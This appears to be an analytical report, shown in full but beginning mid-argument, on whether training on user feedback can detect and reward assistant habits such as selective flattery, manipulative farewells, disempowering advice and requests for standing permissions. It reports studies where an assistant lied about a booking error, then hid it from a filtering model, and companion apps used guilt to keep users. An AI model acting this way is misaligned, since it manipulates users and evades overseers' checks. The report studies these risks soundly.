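In the experiment where only 2% of users were gullible, the model could see a short history of each user, and this kind of targeting greatly reduces the data required. Suppose flattery raises a gullible user's rating by one standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. Averaged over all users, the effect is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 80,000 conversations. Detecting the effect among gullible users alone takes 32 conversations, which a company would collect in about 1,600 conversations overall. If flattery also lowered everyone else's rating by just over 0.02 standard deviations, its average effect would be negative. A policy that could not tell users apart would then learn to stop flattering, but a policy that could identify the gullible 2% would learn to flatter them.

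Countermeasures had limited success. Safety examples made little difference even when they filled 75% of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of making the booking. It still avoided mentioning the error, and the second model was less likely to catch this new behavior.

### What users of Claude rate highly

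To estimate how often real assistants behave in such ways, *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript whether the user was harmed. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. In a check, over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade on a four-level scale.

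Anthropic reports severe cases at rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree emphatically with what the user already suspected, and users mostly sought this out.

These rates give a rough idea of the action share, *p*. If severe distortion of beliefs raised ratings by 0.1 standard deviations, detecting the effect at a rate of 1 in 1,300 would take about a million rated conversations. Detecting an effect of 0.01 would take 100 million. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. At a share of 8%, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about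 11,000 conversations. A model could therefore learn the habit in conversations about relationships long before there was enough data to detect its effect in programming.

To see what users think of such conversations, the researchers examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average, although confounding could explain the difference.

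Ratings were lower than average, however, when users appeared to have already acted on Claude's value judgements or on messages it had written for them. Some of these users had sent such a message to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it. The benefit *B* can therefore change sign as the window gets longer. But users who had come to believe something false kept giving above-average ratings even when they seemed to have acted on the belief, so a longer window corrects the reward only if the user notices the harm.

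The test that found no strong preference for disempowering replies in a preference model avoids this confounding, because it compares replies to the same prompt. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. For each conversation, the preference model chose the best of 32 replies, and another model judged whether that reply was disempowering.

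A test that picks the best of 32 replies to each of 360 prompts could easily miss a weak preference for disempowering replies. Suppose half the replies are disempowering and the preference model scores them 0.1 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, picking the best of 32 would raise the share of disempowering replies by about five percentage points. The standard error of that share can be as large as 2.6 points, so the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance. An advantage of 0.01 standard deviations would raise the share by only half a point, but it could still influence further training against the same preference model.

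### Randomised trials of flattering chatbots

Most of the recent randomised trials concern *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than they deserve. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified in one group and unjustified in the other.

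People who were told they were right rated the quality of the answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 0.61 points higher. The confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.4 and 2.0 points, so both effects are slightly above 0.3 standard deviations. That is 30 times the effect assumed for the coding assistant, and a few hundred conversations would be enough to detect it. But the comparison group talked to a model instructed to condemn them, and few deployed assistants would vary that much between two replies to the same person. Stated intentions are also an imperfect guide to whether people return.

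*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a milder alternative, an AI that offers several perspectives and takes no side. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either this neutral AI or one that affirmed their views. Those who used the affirming AI rated it much higher for emotional support but not for practical advice. In another, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance.

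Their longest experiment comes closest to measuring influence that builds up over time. For three weeks, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three AIs every other day or were in a control group without an AI. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming AI than with the neutral one, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations after about ten conversations. Split equally, that is about 0.02 standard deviations per conversation, but the shift appeared early and persisted, so the first few conversations may have caused most of it.

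*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) likewise reports that emotional support from an AI shifts preferences even in people who did not choose it. Participants in that trial talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Both trials measured whom people would turn to, whereas a company would record whether they came back to the app. A person can feel more inclined to ask an AI for advice without opening the app more often.

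Beyond some point, more flattery may also stop raising satisfaction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no such instructions. People rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 0.64 points lower than with the unmodified one on a five-point scale. But they rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. The number of exchanges per discussion, which averaged 3.4, didn't differ significantly either.

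If a model already flatters, more flattery may therefore raise the measured outcome only slightly, while a little flattery from an accurate model would raise it a lot. The evidence for such a limit is weak, though, because the comparison had only about 50 people per version. It had 80% power only for differences of more than half a standard deviation, and would usually have failed to detect an effect as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found.

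### When holding on to users drives them away

Some ways of influencing users raise an immediate outcome but damage a later one. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that in 37% of 1,200 farewells, companion apps tried to keep the user from leaving with guilt, curiosity or similar appeals, such as an offer to show a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

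The people who stayed were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. Rewarding a model for the number of messages in a conversation would therefore train it to use these tactics, whereas rewarding it for use a month later might train it to avoid them. The tactics can also be used in only some conversations, because many users leave without saying goodbye. Only 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for well-being, contained a farewell.

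*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had participants either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This makes it doubtful that weeks of companionship alone form a habit, but the trial compares two activities, so it can't show how the effect of one chatbot reply differs from that of another.

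The table lists the standardised effects from these trials. The effects for the ratings by Cheng and colleagues and for the comparison with word games are conversions from the published results.

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | *d* | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that approves or disapproves of the user | Rated quality | 0.33 | 150 |
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that approves or disapproves of the user | Intention to use it again | 0.31 | 170 |
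| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming or neutral AI, one conversation | Rated emotional support | 0.54 | 55 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming or neutral AI, three weeks | Inclination to ask the AI instead of friends and family | 0.19 | 440 |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Companion chatbot or word games | Continued after the study | −0.81 | 24 |

All of these trials compare people who received consistently different treatment, usually because the researchers told the AI how to behave. The differences between a policy's answers during training would be much smaller, such as one extra compliment in an otherwise identical answer. So the effects in the table are better treated as upper values for ordinary flattery than as typical ones.

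### What a whole training change achieves

Product experiments give a more realistic estimate, because they measure what real users do when a company changes its entire model. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses a generative model to choose videos for its two main apps. The company's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a new version of the model with the old one in a week-long test on 5% of the traffic. The new version had a different architecture and learned from users' viewing behaviour. It increased time spent in the apps by 0.47% on one and 0.74% on the other, and a measure of seven-day retention by 0.07% and 0.03% respectively.

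In a separate test, the developers measured the gain from training on viewing behaviour alone. They rewarded the model for videos that a user had watched for unusually long compared with others of similar length in their history, and penalised it for explicit dislikes. On the main app, time spent rose by 0.17% when the training data came from the older recommendation system, and by 0.23% when it also included the model's own recommendations. Comments fell by 5% in the first case and rose by 6% in the second. The same kind of training can therefore appear harmful or beneficial depending on which outcome a company records.

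Converting such percentages into standardised effects requires knowing how much users differ. If the standard deviation of time spent were equal to its mean, a gain of 0.47% would be about 0.005 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 730,000 users per group. Detecting the effect of a habit that contributed a hundredth of that gain would take over seven billion users per group.

Retention can change even less. *SERM* (2026), a paper on a model for ranking search results, reports a 0.036% gain in 14-day retention with a p-value of 0.028. If the model had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur 2.8% of the time. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.016%, so the test had an 80% or better chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was at least about 0.046%.

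Some changes have much larger effects. *AIGQ* (2026), a model that suggests searches on the shopping site Taobao, raised seven-day retention by 3.7% in a thirty-day test. That is about a hundred times the smaller of Kuaishou's two gains, so with the same noise, detecting it would take about one ten-thousandth as many users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained its social chatbots. Seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

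Meta's developers found signals from users noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. They also predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. When most of the reward comes from annotators, swaying a user increases it much less, unless the same reply also appeals to the annotators.

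These totals limit how much a common habit can contribute, but they hardly constrain a rare habit's effect on the people it reaches, because that effect is averaged over all users. If a new version manipulated an additional 2% of its users and each of them spent 10% more time in the app, total time would rise by 0.2%, nearly as much as Kuaishou gained from learning from viewing behaviour on its main app. If the version manipulated only one additional user in a thousand, with the same 10% increase, total time would rise by 0.01%. The habit could therefore have a large effect on those few people without visibly changing the product's results.

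### Influence that pays later and elsewhere

None of these studies measures real-world gains from slow influence, such as a standing permission, a place as default reviewer, control over a budget or a company's growing dependence on one system. The closest evidence comes from a simulation in which users' decisions affected their later ratings, and a three-week trial in which people became more inclined to ask an AI for advice. The simulation had the gain built in, and the trial did not measure whether the inclination led to more use. Evidence about flattery cannot fill this gap, because flattery is rewarded with an immediate rating, while the benefit of a permission comes through work that nobody has yet requested.

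A company could measure part of the payoff with an experiment. The assistant would ask for standing permission as usual, but the company would leave a random half of the granted permissions inactive, with the programmers' consent. Comparing the two groups of projects over several months would give a direct estimate of *B* and of how much of it arrives each week. The company's reward rules would determine *w* and *c*.

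Until someone runs such an experiment, any value of δ for this kind of influence is a guess, and small errors in the factors multiply. In the standing permission example, tripling all four factors would make δ 81 times as large and reduce the episodes needed per group to about 150, while dividing them all by three would raise that number to 6.3 billion.

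## How many episodes deployments produce, and how many are independent

A popular AI product produces 150 episodes in moments. It is much less clear that any product produces 6.3 billion useful ones, because companies publish their user numbers but rarely how many separate outcomes they record and train on.

### Users, messages and requests

OpenAI's products had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The best public count of messages is older. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the United Nations University's summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), reports that over 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. That is about 25 messages per user per week. If that average has not changed, 1.2 billion users send about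 30 billion messages a week.

The average has probably risen, which adds episodes without adding people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that among business users, requests per active user grew by a factor of 1.4 between April and November 2026, and requests to the most capable models by a factor of 3.5.

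Google's Gemini app has over a billion monthly users, but Alphabet's results give no figure for daily use (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The market research firm Comscore estimated that Gemini received 30% of American prompts to seven assistants in June 2026, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. Developers who build on Google's models also send and receive nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments a model processes) every minute, or about 46 trillion a day. Much of that traffic runs inside other companies' software, so Google may never learn whether the work succeeded.

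The public figures for agents, which carry out whole tasks, again count people. OpenAI's Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had over 35 million, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). If we assume that each user started ten tasks a week, OpenAI would see over 350 million agent tasks a week.

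### Cursor's training loops

Heavy use matters here only if a company trains on it, and Cursor has described its training in the most detail. Its autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change after every keystroke or cursor movement. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day when *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) described how it was trained. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

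Releasing a new version of Tab and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At the published rate, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time, though it shows a suggestion for only some of them. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

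Composer, Cursor's agent model, has a slower loop, with each cycle taking about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current *checkpoint* (a saved version of the model), turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests for regressions and releases the updated model. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that agent edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses took 10.3% less time. They gave no sample sizes or margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative gain on a base rate of 60%, detecting it would take about 20,500 episodes per version.

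Cursor does not say how many episodes a batch contains. If a batch has five billion tokens and an episode takes 50,000, it contains 100,000 episodes. Suppose the assistant asks for standing permission in 1% of them, and asking has a standardised effect of 0.01. The expected t-statistic in that batch is then 0.31, which means the random error is about three times the size of the effect. Even if the assistant asked in half of all episodes, the expected t-statistic would be only 1.6. This helps to explain why Cursor needs large batches, even though the improvements it is training for are much larger than this effect.

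Simulated training is less noisy than deployment, even with the same number of attempts, because the model can try the same problem several times. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes giving the model several attempts at each coding problem and updating it on the quality of each solution. A hard problem lowers the scores of all the attempts, so its difficulty cancels when the developer compares them. If differences between problems account for half the variance in outcomes, comparing attempts at the same problem takes half as many attempts as comparing attempts at different problems, for the same precision. In deployment, a programmer usually sees one attempt at a request, so the company has to estimate how well another would have done.

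### Episodes with an outcome, and episodes used in training

The simplest loss is episodes that end without a recorded outcome. Autocomplete loses few episodes this way once the model shows a suggestion, because the programmer either accepts it or keeps typing. A chat user, however, can leave without rating anything. Chatterji and colleagues classified nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations as practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The results of these conversations often appear outside the app, such as when someone repairs a tap or sends a letter.

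A company could instead record whether each user returns the next day, which gives an outcome for everyone. But a user who had six conversations on Monday provides only one outcome for all six. That outcome also depends on whether they had a reason to use the app on Tuesday.

The company may then train on only part of what it records. Processing every episode is expensive, some users opt out, and some business contracts forbid training on customers' data. If a fraction *f* of episodes have an outcome and a fraction *h* of those enter training, only *fhN* of *N* episodes remain, and the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(fh). This assumes the lost episodes resemble the ones that remain.

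For a chat service with 30 billion messages a week, suppose that a conversation contains five user messages, that users rate 1% of conversations, and that the company trains on a tenth of the rated ones. The company then trains on 6 million of the 6 billion weekly conversations. If the action occurs in 1% of conversations in both cases, the smallest effect the company could detect with 80% power rises from 0.00036 standard deviations with all 6 billion to 0.0115 with the 6 million. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows that the number of weekly users alone is a poor guide to which effects the company could detect.

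### Many episodes from one user

Some people give a thumbs up to almost everything, and others only ever complain, so ten ratings from one person are worth fewer than ten independent ones. Let ρ be the correlation between two outcomes of the same user, and let each user contribute *m* episodes. The variance of one user's total is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², whereas *m* independent outcomes would have a total variance of mσ². The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

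design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. If the 6 million rated conversations come from 600,000 people who had ten each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the effective sample size is about 2.1 million.

Real users' ratings are spread much less evenly. Suppose nine people in ten rate one conversation each and the tenth rates 91. The average is still ten per person, but most ratings come from the heavy users, so the group size in the formula has to be averaged over episodes rather than people. That average is (9 × 1² + 91²)/100, or about 83. The design effect becomes 17.4, and the 6 million conversations carry about as much information as 345,000 independent ones.

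| Step | Value | Basis | Remaining per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | Published, September 2026 | – |
| Messages per user | 25 a week | Calculated from mid-2025 figures, assumed unchanged | 30 billion messages |
| Messages per conversation | 5 | Assumed | 6 billion conversations |
| Share with a rating | 1% | Assumed | 60 million |
| Share used in training | 10% | Assumed | 6 million |
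| Design effect, with a few heavy users | 17.4 | Assumed | 345,000 independent observations |

As in the YouTube experiments, more data from the same people soon adds little. As *m* grows, each user's contribution approaches that of 1/ρ independent observations, which is five when ρ is 0.2. The 600,000 users could therefore never provide more than 3 million effective observations, however long the company followed them. If each user rated 15 conversations instead of ten, the company would have 50% more data but only about 11% more effective observations.

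However, the full design effect applies only if the policy treats each user consistently. Let ρₐ be the correlation between the policy's choices in two episodes with the same user, where the choice is to take the influence-acquiring action or not. For groups of equal size, the design effect for a comparison between episodes with and without the action is

1 + (m − 1)ρₐρ

If the model flatters at random, regardless of the user, ρₐ is zero and there is no penalty, because a generous rater is equally generous to flattering and plain replies. If ρₐ is 0.1, the design effect for the uneven group of users is about 2.6, and the 6 million conversations are equivalent to 2.3 million independent ones instead of 345,000.

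Repeated users are therefore a weak objection to the idea that training could detect scattered flattery, but a much stronger one when influence lasts. Once a programmer grants a standing permission, it applies in every later episode with that programmer, so ρₐ for *having* the permission is close to one. The company may then record 500 edits that all follow from a single grant. Storing a note such as "this user prefers agreement" also creates a lasting difference in how an assistant treats that user.

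### Shocks that reach everyone at once

Some events also affect many users' outcomes at once. An outage annoys all of them on the same afternoon, and a broken update to a popular software library may ruin thousands of edits. With five-hour batches, the time of day matters too, since one batch may come mostly from programmers in Asia and the next mostly from programmers in Europe.

Such shocks distort a comparison only a little when one version of the model takes the action in some episodes and not in others during the same hours. The outage lowers the average outcome both with and without the action, so the difference stays about the same. Shocks distort the comparison far more when a company compares one version with the next. All the episodes in a batch then share the same shock, and collecting more of them makes the batch's average more precise but doesn't remove the shock.

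Suppose the share of kept edits drifts from one five-hour window to the next with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, for reasons unrelated to the model. The difference between two windows then has a standard error of at least 0.7 points, even with unlimited episodes. If a company alternated between two versions, the ordinary sample-size formula would apply with windows as the observations. Detecting a difference of half a point would take 16 windows per version, or about a week in total, while detecting 0.05 points would take 1,600 per version, or nearly two years.

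Running both versions at the same time on different users, as in an A/B test, removes this problem. A company that watches its retention chart after each release gets only one observation per release.

### Outcomes for whole teams, firms and countries

The outcomes that matter most to a company often occur once for a whole group. A business renews or cancels its contract, and a government changes its procurement rules for every office. IT之家 also reports that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products. If each produced 1,000 episodes, there would be 2.5 billion episodes but only 2.5 million contracts.

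If the company records only an average outcome for each firm, it loses information even when episodes are independent. A model that asks for permission in 1% of episodes does so about ten times in each firm's 1,000, give or take three, so all firms receive nearly the same treatment. Comparing their averages gives the company only as much information as one independent episode per firm, or 2.5 million from the 2.5 billion episodes. If the episodes within a firm also have a correlation of 0.05, the firms' lasting differences add a design effect of about 51, which reduces the 2.5 million to about 49,000.

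If countries are the unit of analysis, very few independent observations remain. Even if a company could give one version of a model to 100 countries and another version to 100 others, the two groups would have to differ by 0.4 standard deviations for the comparison to have 80% power.

Group outcomes can still show influence that individual outcomes miss entirely. When an assistant persuades a manager to buy it for the whole team, the firm's spending rises, and the AI company could attribute that increase to the persuasion. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each success raises a firm's spending by a full standard deviation. The average effect is then 0.01 standard deviations, which 160,000 firms per group are enough to detect. If the assistant makes one attempt in each of a randomly chosen half of the firms, OpenAI has nearly eight times as many business customers as this comparison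 requires.

### When the outcome arrives after the model has changed

A model that changes every five hours goes through 432 versions in 90 days. A contract renewal or a settled habit of relying on the assistant can easily take that long to appear, and by then hundreds of newer versions will have followed the one that led to it.

A company that waits 90 days for each outcome can still collect as many outcomes. After the first 90 days, it could train each day on the episodes from 90 days earlier. But those episodes would come from an older version of the model, and a policy gradient is exact only for on-policy data, meaning episodes produced by the version now in training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain stress this when explaining why they release new versions of Tab so quickly. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues add that training on another version's data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour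 past the point where it still improves the objective. If a behaviour stopped improving outcomes today, training on old episodes would keep rewarding it for three months.

Developers can correct for outdated data with *importance weighting*. They multiply each old episode's contribution by *w*, the current version's probability of producing that response divided by the old version's. Responses that the current version would rarely produce then count for little, while a few others count for a great deal. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of episodes when all weights are equal and approaches one when a single episode dominates.

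The loss can build up quickly. Suppose each new version shifts the logarithm of a response's probability by a small random amount with variance 0.01. One update leaves 99% of the effective sample. If there are 432 such shifts in three months and they are independent, their variances add up to 4.32, and the fraction left is e^−4.32, or 1.3%. A million episodes from three months ago would then be equivalent to about 13,000 new ones. The loss is greater for long agent tasks than for short replies, because small changes in the probability of each word accumulate over thousands of words. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes updating the model partway through a long attempt, even in simulated training, so that the later parts of the attempt come from a more recent version.

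A developer could limit the correction to a single choice, such as whether the assistant asked for permission. The weights would then vary much less, and most of the old data would remain useful. But this works only if asking for permission has the same effect now as it did 432 versions ago, when the assistant may have been worse at using the permissions it received.

The company can avoid outdated data by keeping the model fixed until the outcomes arrive, but it would then make about four updates a year instead of 1,750. Or it can train on an early signal, such as next-day use, that predicts the later outcome. The model then learns about slow influence only to the extent that its benefits show up the next day.

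### Autocomplete, chat and long agent tasks

The three kinds of product in the table differ in both the number of outcomes and the information in each.

| | Autocomplete | Chat | Long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published volume | 400 million requests a day (Cursor Tab) | 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025 (ChatGPT) | No number of tasks, but over 35 million weekly users (Codex and ChatGPT Work) |
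| Usual outcome | Programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion | Rating, next message or return visit | User accepts, corrects or discards finished work |
| Typical delay | Seconds | Minutes to days | Hours or longer |
| Figures that one has to assume | Share of requests with a visible suggestion, requests per programmer | Conversations per user, share with an outcome, share used in training | Tasks per user, share with a clear verdict, share used in training |

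Autocomplete produces the most outcomes relative to the delay in observing them, but a suggestion of a few lines has little room to gain influence. It might steer a programmer towards code that Tab is good at completing, but the benefit would come in later suggestions, which are rewarded separately. Chat allows far more influence over what people believe and want, but its results are recorded less reliably.

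Agent tasks are becoming longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be less frequent but "crisper", because the user judges a complete result instead of a single edit.

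The benefit of that crispness can be roughly estimated. If a yes-or-no signal is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the true answer is yes or no, the measured effect is 1 − 2*e* times the true effect. Suppose that whether an edit survives for an hour misrepresents its usefulness 20% of the time, while a verdict on finished work is wrong only 5% of the time. The measured effects are then 60% and 90% of the true ones. Because the required number of episodes is inversely proportional to the square of the measured effect, one verdict provides as much information as about 2.25 edits. If each task replaced 50 edits, this would not make up for having fewer episodes.

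A long task can also increase the influence effect. A programmer who watches each edit can approve commands immediately, so a standing permission saves a few seconds. If the programmer has gone home and the agent has to stop at the first command that needs approval, the same permission may determine whether any work is finished by morning. Suppose asking for it at the start raises the share of accepted tasks from 60% to 65%, ten times the half-point increase assumed for single edits. Detecting the effect then takes about 1,500 tasks per group, roughly a hundredth of the 154,000 edits needed before. Even if there are only a fiftieth as many tasks as edits, the company could detect the effect in half the time. Most of the permission's benefit also falls within the episode in which the agent asked for it, so training doesn't have to connect the request with work done weeks later.

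But one verdict now covers hours of the agent's work, and outcomes from the same person may be closely related. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. If three agents work on the same code, a single broken test can spoil all their results. If the correlation between those results were 0.8, the three tasks would provide about as much information about the programmer's usual acceptance rate as 1.2 independent tasks.

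## When more data does not help: confounding and selective recording

These sample sizes are valid only if all the error in the comparison is random. Confounding and selective recording of outcomes add bias, which does not shrink as the number of episodes grows.

### Bias and variance

The *bias* of an estimate, *b*, is the gap between the true effect and the value that the estimate would settle on with unlimited data. The random part of the error has variance *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of episodes and *V* is σ²/(p(1 − p)), as in the formula for rare actions. The average squared error is the sum of the two parts:

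mean squared error = b² + V/N

More episodes shrink only *V*/*N*. Once *N* is larger than *V*/*b*², most of the error is bias.

Suppose half of the coding assistant's episodes come from tidy projects, where programmers keep 65% of edits, and half from messy ones, where they keep 55%. The assistant asks for standing permission in 1.2% of episodes in tidy projects and 0.8% in messy ones, and asking has no effect on whether programmers keep edits. Six in ten requests occur in tidy projects, so programmers keep 61% of edits after a request and 60% otherwise. The comparison is biased by one percentage point, twice the influence effect assumed for the assistant so far.

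In this example, bias exceeds random error beyond about 240,000 episodes. Going from a million episodes to a billion reduces the typical error only from 1.12 percentage points to 1.01, but it raises the t-statistic from 2 to 65. The extra data mainly makes the company more confident in an effect that doesn't exist. If asking actually lowered the share of kept edits by half a percentage point, the comparison would still show a gain of half a point.

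### Wrong answers from very large samples

Lewis and Reiley's experiment with 1.6 million of a retailer's customers shows how large this bias can be. They assigned 1.3 million people to the campaign, and 868,000 of them saw an ad. To find out what an analyst without an experiment would have concluded, they ignored the control group and compared the people in the campaign group who saw ads with those who did not. Lewis and colleagues report that the ads then appeared to reduce sales, with an estimated effect three times as large as the experimental one and opposite in sign. This estimate was also highly statistically significant, unlike the experimental one. People who browsed Yahoo! heavily saw more ads, but they bought less from this retailer in any case and had done so before the campaign.

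In another of their examples, the bias went the other way. On the day of a one-day campaign, people who saw the ad made about twice as many searches related to the brand as usual. But the increase was almost the same among people randomly assigned an unrelated ad, because people who are unusually active online on a given day do more of everything. The ad itself raised searches by 5.1%.

Confounding can distort small effects by many times their size. In a typical retail advertising campaign, a hidden difference between viewers and non-viewers that explained 0.01% of the variation in sales would bias the estimate by about four times the true effect. By contrast, when economists estimate how much schooling raises wages, the bias is roughly an eighth of the effect. Suppose an assistant asks for permission in one episode in a thousand, and asking changes the outcome by 0.01 standard deviations.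 A hidden difference that explained the same share of the variation in outcomes as in the advertising example would bias the estimate by about 32 times the effect.

Lewis and Reiley removed most of the bias by comparing each customer's purchases before and during the campaign, which brought their estimate close to the experimental one. This method works only if the differences between customers stay constant, so it would not correct for a customer browsing much more than usual on a particular day.

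*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether knowing more about each user can correct for confounding, using 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook with a median of 7.3 million users each. The researchers set the control groups aside and tried to recover the experimental results from over 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of who would buy. One method matched users who had been equally likely to see the ad, and the other used machine learning to predict both exposure and purchases.

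| Outcome | Median increase, randomised experiment | Machine-learning estimate | Matching estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Items added to a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The researchers blame the data more than the methods. An auction determines which ad each user sees, and Facebook does not keep everything that went into each auction.

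*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of 12 Facebook trials, found that such estimates are sometimes close to the truth, but that it is hard to predict when. It illustrates the bias with a hypothetical jewellery campaign. The targeting system soon detects that women buy the jewellery more often than men and shows women more of the ads, so the people who see the ads would have bought more than other people even without seeing them. A trained assistant also targets its actions, because training makes it take each action more often in the situations where that action has worked.

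### What the policy's own sampling protects against

Unlike Facebook's analysts, a company that trains an assistant can know exactly how the assistant chose each action. The request and the files in view set the probability that the assistant asks for permission, and nothing else about the programmer can affect the choice, so it amounts to a small randomised trial within each situation.

The policy gradient uses this without anyone having to match similar episodes. If the only choice is whether to ask, the rule multiplies the outcome of each episode with a request by one minus the probability of asking, and the outcome of each episode without one by the negative of that probability. In tidy projects, these weights are 0.988 and −0.012. Since 1.2% of those episodes contain a request, the weights sum to zero on average, so the high share of kept edits in tidy projects cancels and only the difference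 made by asking remains. If asking makes no difference, the expected update is zero, whereas the simple comparison showed a gain of a full percentage point.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that standard reinforcement learning assumes no hidden common cause of the action and the reward. On-policy data meets this condition because the action depends only on the context and on chance. Confounding is therefore a weaker objection to on-policy training than to an analyst's comparison of logged episodes.

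The cancellation is exact only on average. One batch may by chance contain more requests in tidy projects than another, so differences between situations still add noise.

The protection also covers only the model's random choice of action. Who sends the request, who rates the answer, and which results the company keeps are not random.

### Reward models fitted to pooled ratings

Many developers fit a *reward model* to the ratings (a preference model is one kind) and train the policy to get high scores from it, rather than training on the ratings directly. The policy still samples its own actions, but its reward can reflect a confounded association that the reward model learned from the ratings.

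*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the problem to users rating answers to their own prompts. In its example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also prefer such answers. A reward model trained on the text without information about the user could learn to reward jargon for everyone, and a policy trained with it would then use more jargon with patients.

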